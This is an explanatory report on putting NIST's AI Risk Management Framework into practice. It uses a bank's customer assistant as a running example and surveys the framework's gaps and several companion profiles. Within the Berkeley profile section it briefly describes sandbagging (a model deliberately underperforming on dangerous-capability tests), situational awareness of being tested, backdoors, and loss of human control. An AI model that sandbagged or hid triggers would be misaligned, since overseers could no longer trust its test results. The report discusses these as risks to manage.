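# Putting AI risk management frameworks into practice: guidance on assessment and mitigation

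## What an AI risk management framework is

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out what an organisation should decide, do and record to keep the harm its AI systems might cause within acceptable limits. Companies that build AI models use such frameworks, as do the businesses and public agencies that buy the models. A leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its guidance is voluntary and covers every sector. It mostly describes results for an organisation to reach, without specifying the steps. Much of the work since 2023, at NIST and elsewhere, has gone into supplying those steps.

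### Risk and its vocabulary

NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST adapted the definition in part from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The consequences can be good or bad, though most practical work deals with the bad ones.

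A bank might put an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts and charges. The assistant runs on a language model, a system that generates text and sometimes gives fluent but wrong answers. That tendency is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, but it harms no one until a customer relies on a wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant holds 100,000 conversations a month and misstates a charge in one in 500. One misinformed customer in ten acts on the error and loses $40. Each month, 200 customers get a wrong answer and 20 of them lose money, for an expected loss of $800. Suppose also that the assistant can look up account records, and that once in a million conversations it shows a customer's details to a fraudster, who takes $50,000. The bank should expect this about once every ten months, at an average cost of $5,000 a month. By this calculation, disclosure is the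 larger risk, even though the bank could run the assistant for half a year without seeing a case. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, are hard to put a price on, so many organisations grade likelihood and severity separately, on scales from low to high.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation will accept to achieve its aims. The bank's board might accept ten misled customers a month, provided the bank compensates them, and one disclosure in ten years. Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, estimating its likelihood and severity, and comparing the result with the tolerance. In this example, the assistant's risks exceed both limits.

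The bank therefore needs mitigations, which are measures that lower the likelihood or severity of a harm. Making the assistant quote charges only from the official price list lowers the likelihood of an error, and prompt refunds lower its severity. Cutting off access to account records would remove the second hazard but make the assistant much less useful. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. If the price list prevents three quarters of the errors, five customers a month still lose money, which is within the board's limit. NIST wants providers to document residual risk because it directly affects users and other people, who have usually had no part in setting the tolerance.

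### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000 arranges this work as a cycle, which organisations applied to factories, loans and computer networks long before they applied it to AI. The bank first sets the context by writing down what the assistant is for, who will use it, which laws apply and how much risk the board will accept. Staff then identify risks, drawing on old complaints, incidents at other firms and people who know how customers behave. Next they estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, perhaps by putting several thousand scripted questions to the assistant and counting the errors.

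The next step, evaluation, compares those estimates with the tolerance and ranks the risks that exceed it. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean a structured test of a system, such as the scripted questions. In the ISO cycle, such tests are part of analysis.

The next step is treatment, in which the bank can mitigate a risk, pass part of the cost to an insurer, accept the risk or drop the feature that creates it. A NIST slide presentation, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, divides the available measures into prevention, such as managing data and modifying the model, and response, such as incident plans and a way to switch the system off. Finally, the bank monitors the assistant in use and returns to the earlier steps with what it learns.

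NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can backfire by using scarce staff and money on small problems. When severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk.

### What makes AI harder

The cycle works best when an organisation knows what its system will do, who will use it and how often similar systems have failed, but with AI it often knows none of these well.

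One reason is that many AI models are general-purpose. A model that explains overdraft fees can also give tax advice or write computer code unless someone prevents it, so the bank cannot list every use in advance. The company that trained the model is even less able to do so because, as NIST observes, developers often have no information about how others will use their systems.

An AI system's behaviour can also change because, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) to the AI RMF, training data can shift over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and alter how the system works. A supplier may also replace the model behind the assistant, in which case the bank's test results no longer describe the system it runs. Even if the system is stable, laboratory measurements may not match what happens with real customers.

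The supply chain can also make risk harder to measure. One company may train the model, a second package it as a customer-service product and a third host it before the bank connects it to its own records. NIST points out that the developer and the deployer may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not reveal its methods. If it doesn't, part of the bank's risk estimate depends on tests the bank cannot inspect.

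There is also little record of past harm. A bank estimating loan defaults can consult decades of repayments, but it has nothing comparable for an AI assistant it launched last year. Failures are easy to miss because a customer who receives a plausible wrong answer may never find out. NIST reported in 2023 that the field lacked consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and cautioned that people can oversimplify or game the measures they adopt. It added that failure to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low. Readers of a risk register can easily mistake a blank entry for a low risk.

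Even a good error rate needs a baseline for comparison. Call-centre staff also misquote charges, and the assistant may do better than they do. But NIST considers the human baseline difficult to establish systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people and make different mistakes.

### Frameworks, standards, guidelines and laws

Organisations can use several kinds of document to handle these difficulties, and some are more binding than others. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. A recognised body such as ISO adopts a standard by consensus among experts. Some standards contain requirements that an auditor can check, while others contain only advice. A guideline recommends a way of doing a particular task. A framework is broader and looser than any of these. It organises a whole field of activity, and standards and guidelines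 fill in the detail.

Two ISO standards from 2023 often appear alongside the AI RMF. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. Independent auditors can certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying the ISO 31000 cycle to AI and contains no requirements for certification, so it is both a standard and a guideline.

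The AI RMF is voluntary. An organisation may adopt all, some or none of it, and NIST does not inspect, fine or certify anyone under it. Existing law still applies, and NIST tells organisations to follow the rules that already govern their sector.

The AI RMF is voluntary, but after it appeared, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients that NIST publications often become standard industry practice and that regulators may use them as a yardstick. The firm gave the example of a 2016 blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that the core functions of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework corresponded with lapses it had alleged in enforcement cases. This cybersecurity precedent does not establish that the commission will treat the AI RMF in the same way.

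### How Congress ordered the AI RMF

Congress ordered NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of the annual defence authorisation law. Despite the year in its name, the Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode a presidential veto of the defence law, as the law firm Wiley recounted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*.

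The provision is now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*). It gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and required periodic updates. The framework had to "identify and provide" standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures and processes for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It also had to include common definitions for properties such as safety, privacy and fairness, and case studies of the framework in use. Congress barred NIST from requiring any specific technology product.

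NIST began developing its framework with a formal request for information. It then published a concept paper and two drafts for public comment, and held three workshops and many smaller meetings. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and is now revising it, partly for political reasons. NIST notes above the current text that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

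### "Super intelligence" in US document titles

Much of NIST's recent guidance appears under an unfamiliar name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the instruction covers new reports, websites, policy documents and correspondence. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

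The order gives SI the definition that federal law already gave to AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. The new name therefore does not narrow the subject to more powerful systems, and the bank's assistant counts as SI in a federal report. In the technology industry, by contrast, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Usage within government remains mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

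NIST uses the new term in new work. In November 2026 it published a report on a workshop about "SI Incident Management" and a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, which NIST (2026) announced as an "SI Report". The same month CAISSI, its centre for testing and guidance on advanced AI, issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The older framework has kept its title, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, renamed by 30 September 2026) still lists it as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

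The lawyer Dickey (2026) argues in *AI by any other name?* that organisations are left with two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. The two could also diverge in meaning over time. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of SI and possible changes to the existing definition of AI.

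### Outcomes and procedures

NIST intended the AI RMF to turn principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, into concrete targets and actions. Many organisations had already published such principles, but according to NIST's slides, these "remained too high-level for implementers". The AI RMF goes further than a list of principles, with four broad functions divided into numbered outcomes, but it falls well short of a manual. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that contains the outcomes, states that the actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence of steps.

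An organisation achieves the outcome numbered MAP 1.5 by determining and documenting its risk tolerance. One bank might write only that it has "a low appetite for customer harm". Another might set a ceiling of ten misled customers a month, specify how to count them and name the manager who must suspend the assistant when the count exceeds it. Both banks could report the outcome as achieved, but an outsider could not compare their tolerances, and only the second bank has a rule that could stop the assistant. Implementation guidance would close this gap with instructions specific enough for two organisations to carry out the same step in a comparable way.

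Congress had asked for procedures as well as guidelines, but the framework does not set out detailed ones. NIST meant it to serve organisations of every size in every sector, and a procedure that suits a bank's AI assistant may be useless for a hospital scanner or a hiring tool. Detailed procedures also go out of date quickly when the technology changes, and they make it easy for staff to complete the paperwork without thinking about the risk. NIST put more of the practical advice in a companion Playbook, which is also voluntary and which NIST can revise separately.

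These are reasonable grounds for flexibility, but they explain only part of the gap. Some procedures were missing because nobody yet knew how to write them, as the lack of agreed measurements shows. Others depend on how much harm is acceptable, which NIST declined to decide. Where no sector guideline exists, NIST tells organisations to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance themselves, and they can then use the framework to manage risk against it. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where problems in specifying a tolerance remain unresolved.

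## How NIST's framework is built and what it leaves open

The AI RMF has two parts. In Part 1, NIST explains what it means by risk, identifies the framework's intended users and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Part 2, the Core, lists the outcomes NIST wants organisations to achieve. Two companion documents, the Playbook and a profile for generative AI, add suggested actions.

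### Characteristics and functions

NIST's seven characteristics are validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. For the bank's assistant, validity and reliability mostly mean quoting the right charge every time. A secure and resilient assistant withstands attempts to trick it into revealing account records, and the bank can restore it quickly after an attack. Explainability matters when a customer disputes an answer and staff have to work out where it came from. A fair assistant serves customers equally well whether they write in Spanish or English.

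These aims can conflict. If the bank keeps full transcripts, it can account for mistakes more easily, but it also holds more private information that could leak.

The Core has four functions. Each contains categories, which group related outcomes, and each category contains subcategories, the numbered outcomes themselves.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example of an outcome |
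|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 | GOVERN 1.6: an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | Establish a system's context and identify its risks | 5 | 18 | MAP 1.5: documented risk tolerances |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | MEASURE 2.7: an evaluation of security and resilience |
| Manage | Decide whether to proceed, and respond to risks | 4 | 13 | MANAGE 2.4: a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
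| Total | | 19 | 72 | |

NIST expects most organisations to put the Govern outcomes in place before starting on Map. By the end of Map, the bank should know enough to decide initially whether to build the assistant. It then tests the assistant under Measure and decides under MANAGE 1.1 whether development or deployment should proceed. Measure has the most subcategories because NIST gives each of the seven characteristics its own, from MEASURE 2.5 on validity and reliability to MEASURE 2.11 on fairness.

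Some of these outcomes are worded more strictly than others. MEASURE 2.7 calls for an organisation to evaluate and document a system's security. Under a literal reading, a bank achieves this outcome if it tests its assistant, finds it highly vulnerable to attack and documents the finding. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is stricter because the organisation must demonstrate that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance. The organisation sets that tolerance itself under MAP 1.5, so the strictness of MEASURE 2.6 depends on the level it chose.

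### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

In a slide presentation, NIST described the Playbook as "a more detailed how-to" for the Core. Each entry explains the purpose of one subcategory, suggests actions, lists questions for the organisation to answer in its records and recommends further reading.

The second companion is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. Generative AI produces content such as text, images and audio. NIST wrote the Profile under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST still publishes it. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and NIST offers one way of grouping them:

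- **Malfunction:** confabulation (confident but false output); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; and problems with components from other suppliers.
- **Misuse:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; false or misleading information; obscene or abusive content; and unhealthy relationships between people and AI, such as over-reliance.
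- **Effects on society:** environmental damage and breaches of intellectual property.

Data privacy, the twelfth, belongs in all three groups.

The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions. NIST ties each to a subcategory of the Core and tags it with the risks it addresses. One action for confabulation is to check the sources a system cites, before launch and during use.

Coverage is uneven because NIST drew on a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents and content provenance (records of where content came from). Many subcategories have no actions, and provenance appears under outcomes where readers would not expect it. Three of the nine actions for MEASURE 2.7, the security outcome, deal mainly with the provenance or authenticity of content. One of these is to survey users about their satisfaction with AI-generated material,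 which would do little to help the bank find out whether an attacker could reach its account records.

### From MAP 1.5 to a working limit

The full text of MAP 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A bank applying this to its assistant would next consult the Playbook's chapter on the Map function.

In its *Map* chapter, NIST advises organisations to start with any risk limits that regulators, professional bodies or their sector have already set. An organisation that has to set its own risk tolerance should consider six sources of risk (financial, operational, safety and wellbeing, business, reputational, and model risk) and levels from negligible to critical. If the risks are too difficult to map, it may consider not going ahead.

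For the banking sector, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, produced a framework in 2026 for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI. It includes a method for sorting systems into risk tiers, but the OCC labels both the method and the tier definitions "illustrative".

The Generative AI Profile has no entry for MAP 1.5. Its closest material is under GOVERN 1.3, which concerns how much risk management is needed for a given risk tolerance. The table below lists the relevant suggestions from both companions alongside the decisions they leave to the bank.

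| NIST's suggestion | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Use existing rules on risk criteria and tolerance (Playbook) | Which rules apply to a customer assistant, and which to follow if they conflict |
| Establish tolerance levels and assign oversight to each (Playbook) | How many levels to have, where the assistant belongs, and how many staff watch it |
| Set criteria for different sources and levels of risk (Playbook) | Which harms count, what makes one "critical", and whether a customer's loss weighs as much as the bank's own |
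| Identify a maximum tolerance above which the system does not launch or has to close (Playbook) | The number, its unit, the period it covers, and how certain the bank must be of staying below it |
| Analyse trade-offs between characteristics and document them (Playbook) | Which characteristic gives way, and who may decide |
| Review "off-label" uses (Playbook) | Which uses are off-label, such as tax advice, and how hard to look for them |
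| Consider a list of factors when defining risk tiers (Profile) | How much weight each factor has |
| Establish minimum thresholds for performance before approval (Profile) | What to test, with which questions, and the pass mark |
| Re-evaluate tolerances in view of severe or large-scale harm (Profile) | What counts as severe or large-scale, and what triggers a review |
| Devise a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (Profile) | Who gives the order, how fast the assistant must stop, and what customers use instead |

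The Playbook's documentation questions do not settle these matters. One is how the organisation identified its maximum tolerance, and the bank can answer truthfully that its board discussed it and chose a figure. The entry's more demanding guidance is that decisions on whether to go ahead may reflect stakeholders' feedback but should remain independent of their financial or reputational interests. The bank's board has both kinds of interest in launching the assistant, and NIST does not explain who else should decide.

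### No set tolerance and no required test

The first gap is risk tolerance, which NIST does not prescribe because acceptable risk depends on the use and changes along with systems, policies and norms. NIST's Roadmap, a list of ten priorities for improving the AI RMF, includes guidance on methods for developing reasonable tolerances. That guidance would help organisations choose a limit, but they would still have to make the choice themselves.

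The framework also leaves open how the bank should test whether the assistant meets its limit. Since one wrong answer in ten costs a customer money, the board's limit of ten misled customers a month allows 100 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations, or one per 1,000. Staff put 5,000 scripted questions to the assistant and find three errors. That is 0.6 per 1,000, which is within the limit, but three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.55 per 1,000, which is over the limit.

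NIST recommends reporting uncertainty alongside test results but does not say whether the estimate or its upper bound has to meet the tolerance. Two banks with the same assistant, tolerance and test results could therefore reach opposite decisions and both report that they had followed the framework.

The board's other limit, one disclosure of account details in ten years, is harder to test. Ten years of traffic is 12 million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that disclosures are rarer than one in 12 million, the bank would need to run about 36 million test conversations without a disclosure, equivalent to 30 years of normal use. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones. Under MEASURE 1.1, the bank can document the risk as one it cannot measure, but MEASURE 2.6 still calls for it to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within tolerance. NIST does not explain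 how to reconcile the two.

The Roadmap acknowledges the wider problem and includes plans for tools, benchmarks and standardised methods for evaluating AI risks. Some of this work has since appeared outside the AI RMF, including NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities.

### No rule for combining results

MEASURE 2 produces separate findings on accuracy, security, privacy, fairness and more, but MANAGE 1.1 calls for a single decision on whether to proceed. NIST gives no rule for combining the findings into that decision.

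Suppose the assistant makes 0.8 errors per 1,000 conversations in English and 2 per 1,000 in Spanish, and 90% of conversations are in English. The overall rate is 0.92 per 1,000, which meets the limit. If the bank applies the limit to each language separately, the assistant fails in Spanish. Under MEASURE 2.11, the bank would evaluate fairness and document the results, but it could do both and still launch the assistant.

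NIST calls balancing the characteristics of trustworthy AI "a key challenge" in the Roadmap and promises guidance. A later draft on managing technology risk across a whole organisation may help with a related problem. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft explains how to express AI, cybersecurity, privacy and other risks in common financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them. Comments are open until 7 December 2026. Comparing risks this way could help the bank's board divide its budget between the assistant and the payment network, but would not settle whether good English results can make up for poor Spanish ones.

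### No way to match a mitigation to a risk

MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk (mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it) but does not indicate when each is suitable. NIST's Playbook entry, reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, again refers organisations to sector rules. Where no such rules exist, organisations can base their plans on established approaches such as model risk management, which banks use to check the mathematical models behind their lending.

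The bank has at least three ways to reduce the risk of disclosing account details. It could cut off the assistant's access to records, require customers to log in again before the assistant retrieves anything, or scan each answer for personal data before sending it. To choose between them, the bank needs to know how much each one lowers the risk, what it costs and how it can fail. The Core doesn't provide this information. The tags in the Generative AI Profile help partly, because the bank can use them to look up every action that NIST associates with data privacy. However, many of those actions concern policies, records and tests, and the tags don't show how well an action works or whether it is enough. The Roadmap has no item on this gap.

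NIST also narrowed the set of risks that need a planned response. Its first draft covered all the risks an organisation had listed, but the second covered only "the most significant risks". In comments on the second draft, UC Berkeley recommended measuring and responding to all identified risks. In the final version, organisations plan responses to "high priority" risks and measure the most significant risks first. This saves effort, but a mistake in the initial ranking can leave a serious risk without a plan. The bank could easily make that mistake with disclosure, which it may not notice for months.

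### No measure of whether a step was done well

In a concept paper open for comment until January 2022, NIST proposed a structure of Core, profiles and tiers for the AI RMF. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework already had tiers, which describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is, from ad hoc to continuously improving. By the first full draft of the AI RMF, NIST had postponed tiers and would add them later only if stakeholders thought them helpful, and version 1.0 does not include them.

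As a result, the one-line statement about "a low appetite for customer harm" and the detailed ceiling with a named manager both count as achieving MAP 1.5. MEASURE 4 encourages organisations to gather feedback on how well their measurements work, but the organisations judge that feedback themselves. Tiers would at least have given customers and auditors a common scale for challenging an organisation's grade, though organisations could still grade themselves too generously.

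NIST also had no way to tell whether the framework as a whole works. The Roadmap includes plans to measure the framework's effectiveness with specialists in programme evaluation and to develop case studies, which Congress had asked for in 2020. NIST runs a web page with examples of use, but the Roadmap makes NIST's part in all this work depend on available resources. The Roadmap is also out of date. It still lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft, although ISO published that standard in 2023.

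### Severe risks and autonomous agents

NIST advises organisations to halt when catastrophic risks are present, but it does not define "catastrophic" or describe the evidence that should lead a developer to stop.

The Generative AI Profile is more specific, suggesting that developers make a test plan and a response policy before they build highly capable models, and check periodically whether the model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks. However, the Profile covers only risks for which evidence existed in July 2024 and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Its discussion of biological weapons relies on studies in which the language models of the time offered little more help than a search engine. Models have improved greatly since, so an organisation cannot treat that finding as current.

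Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited human supervision. The bank's assistant would become an agent if the bank let it issue refunds and close accounts. Several of the Core's outcomes would still apply, including human oversight (MAP 3.5) and a means of deactivation (MANAGE 2.4). But no subcategory specifically covers the tools, accounts or permissions a system may use. The term "autonomous agents" appears once in the Profile's security actions for MEASURE 2.7, in a long list of threats. The bank would also need to rethink its risk tolerance, because a monthly count of misled customers is far too slow for an agent that could close hundreds of accounts in an hour.

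Newer federal guidance on agents has come from outside the AI RMF. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies tied the practices to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and an organisation that reads only the AI RMF and its companions will miss them.

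### The case for leaving things open

The AI RMF has to serve organisations of every size and sector, so no single risk tolerance could suit all its users. An error rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for questions about bank charges, but not for questions about drug doses. NIST also recognises that small and medium-sized organisations may face different difficulties from large ones. A long list of compulsory tests could deter smaller organisations from using a voluntary framework.

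Some outside readers find the guidance concrete enough to act on. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), points out that the Map guidance recommends stopping systems that exceed an organisation's maximum risk tolerance, and choosing a solution without AI when that would be more trustworthy. Both suggestions could change what the bank does. For example, a searchable price list might answer most questions about charges with no risk of confabulation. But the bank sets its own maximum tolerance, and could set it so high that the stopping rule never applies.

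Of the decisions in the table, the defence justifies leaving the bank to choose how many misled customers it will accept, which harms matter most and how to balance privacy against usefulness. These choices depend on the business and on values, and a federal measurement agency has no special authority to make them for everyone.

Other decisions in the table concern the form a tolerance should take. NIST could recommend that every tolerance have a unit, a period, a required level of confidence, a named person with the power to halt the system and a date for review. A hospital and a bank could both use that template and fill in different numbers. The template could be voluntary, and it would probably help small firms more than large ones, since small firms are less likely to employ anyone who could design their own. The need to serve everyone explains why NIST gives no numbers much better than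 it explains why there is no template. Staff might fill in a template without much thought, but that can happen with the present wording too.

The gap on mitigations is different because stricter wording would not have supplied evidence of their effects. If nobody had measured those effects, NIST could not have published a reliable table of them in 2023.

### The revision

In July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. In the Core, this most clearly affects GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It also affects MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. The Core does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, although MEASURE 2.12 deals with environmental impact. The Generative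 AI Profile refers to false information much more prominently. The instruction names the AI RMF, and NIST has not said whether it will also change the Profile.

The White House presented the change as a way to protect free speech and keep AI free of ideological bias. Supporters can argue that a voluntary framework needs users of all political views, and that guidance on misinformation requires someone to decide what is true. Organisations can also still manage any of these risks without NIST's encouragement.

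The argument against removing the passages is that they serve a purpose in risk management. NIST recommends diverse teams because they are more likely to question assumptions and spot problems. The Playbook attributes this benefit to how the team behaves collectively, regardless of its members' individual beliefs. False information can cause direct financial harm. The Profile cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. A bank has good reason to plan for something similar, such as a fake announcement that it has run out of money.

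Deletion could also accidentally remove a provision on human oversight. GOVERN 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and what their responsibilities are, has little to do with the political dispute but is in the diversity category. It would be lost if NIST removed the whole category without moving it elsewhere. Organisations that arrange their records by NIST's numbering would also have to update them.

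The instruction does not address any of the gaps described above. NIST could use the revision to fill some of them, but it has published no draft that would show whether it intends to. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised AI RMF among its future work, and its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as "being revised". NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so the more practical guidance will change last.

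*NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, on the commercial website CallSphere, reports that NIST published a draft of version 2.0 on 8 April 2026, with a profile for AI agents and a comparison with the EU's AI Act. No such draft appears on NIST's pages. NIST did release a concept note on 7 April for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and CallSphere may have mistaken it for a draft of version 2.0. NIST's topic page on AI, updated on 30 September 2026, lists the note under the AI RMF. The CallSphere article also discusses the consequences for "Washington DC, IL", a place that does not exist. Until NIST publishes a new text, version 1.0 remains current, including the passages that NIST has orders to remove.

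## Profiles, overlays and control lists

An organisation that finds the AI RMF too general can use more specific documents that build on a general framework. Universities, regulators, industry groups and NIST have all written such documents, most of which are profiles, overlays or control lists.

A profile adapts a framework to a particular setting, such as banking or generative AI. It lists the framework's outcomes that matter most in that setting and adds advice on reaching them. A profile for customer assistants might put privacy first and suggest ways to test whether an assistant reveals account details. The ranking suits only the readers it was written for, though, and a vague outcome can stay vague even when it is ranked first.

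An overlay adapts a catalogue of security controls (specific safeguards, such as limits on who can open a file) to one kind of system by adding, dropping or adjusting controls. An organisation that already uses the catalogue therefore gets a ready-made set of changes. Overlays usually don't cover risks that are missing from the catalogue.

A control list turns outcomes into statements that an examiner can check. For example, it can replace "The bank manages changes to its AI models" with "The assistant's owner repeats the error test before a new model goes live", which is easier to check because the examiner can ask for a dated test report. But the bank can produce that report even if the test was too easy to reveal any errors.

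### The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI

The most detailed adaptation of the AI RMF for companies that train large models comes from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adds guidance under all four of NIST's functions and lists nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile. These steps draw on 11 of NIST's 72 subcategories.

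| High-priority step | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Check the other steps before each major decision to continue or stop | MANAGE 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work your organisation is well placed to do | GOVERN 2.1 |
| Set risk tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks | MAP 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses, abuses and impacts | MAP 1.1 |
| Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm | MAP 5.1 |
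| Use red teams (testers who act as attackers) to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses | MEASURE 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | MEASURE 1.1, MEASURE 3.2 |
| Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release | MANAGE 1.3, MANAGE 2.3, MANAGE 2.4 |
| Report risk factors to customers, regulators and affected communities | GOVERN 4.2 |

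The profile adds most to the AI RMF on severe harm. Under MAP 5.1, organisations document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. Barrett and colleagues name factors that could make an impact severe or catastrophic, including misuse for weapons, damage to democratic processes, a model's ability to manipulate people, and loss of human control. They also list correlated failures. If hundreds of banks build assistants on the same model, one flaw could cause all the assistants to mislead customers on the same day, and no bank would see the full scale of the problem in its own records.

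Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, expands the MAP 5.1 guidance on situational awareness. This is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The version also expands the guidance on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer who overlooks either might take a low test score as proof that a model is harmless.

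NIST's GOVERN 2.1 covers clear roles inside one organisation. Barrett and colleagues extend this to the supply chain, where an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. For the bank's assistant, the company that trained the model would search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The bank would test for misquoted charges, because it has the price list and the old complaints.

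Other additions are narrower. The security guidance under MEASURE 2.7 covers the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and warns that developers may be unable to remove some backdoors. The profile's guidance under MANAGE 1.3 includes audits of training data. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers record which mitigations they considered and why they chose the ones they used. A later reviewer can then see what the developer rejected and question the reasons, though the recommendation does not tell a developer which mitigation works best.

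The profile is less helpful for choosing numerical thresholds. Setting thresholds is part of the minimum, but the example in Barrett and colleagues' summary is NIST's advice to halt when catastrophic risks are present, which doesn't include a number.

The nine-step minimum also suits developers much better than it does banks. It includes nothing from MEASURE 2, where NIST puts privacy and fairness, or from the categories on third-party software. The full profile has guidance on both, but a bank that stopped at the minimum could overlook risks from its supplier and to its customers' records. Barrett and colleagues caution that applications in particular sectors may need guidance that the profile does not contain.

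They also tried the draft guidance retrospectively on recent models. Such a trial can show that the guidance is usable, but not that two developers working separately would apply it the same way. AI agents remain on their list of topics for future versions. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that others have since proposed a separate agent profile.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST is writing its own profile on AI and cybersecurity, based on the Cybersecurity Framework instead of the AI RMF. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596), in December 2025. They prepared it through a concept paper, a workshop and three public working sessions, and took comments until 30 January 2026.

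The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, such as the bank's assistant. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as spotting suspicious logins. "Thwart" deals with attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing emails in the bank's name, so even a bank that uses no AI would need its advice.

Tables covering the framework's six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) fill about 70 pages. For each subcategory, they add considerations and proposed priorities specific to AI, with the three focus areas side by side. The same outcome can rank high for protecting an assistant and lower for resisting AI-written fraud. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether this layout was useful or each area should have its own tables, and whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use.

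The choice of parent framework can split a bank's security records. Security staff who know the Cybersecurity Framework can add the AI material to their existing work. But if the team responsible for the assistant follows the AI RMF, its security findings will be under MEASURE 2.7, where the numbering and the neighbouring outcomes are different. Both frameworks also have a function called Govern. Someone at the bank has to connect the two sets of records, or the security team may fix a weakness without the assistant's owner updating the risk estimate.

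### Control overlays for AI systems

Profiles still focus on outcomes. For specific safeguards, NIST is developing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which Megas and colleagues describe as "implementation-focused guidelines". The overlays adapt controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems.

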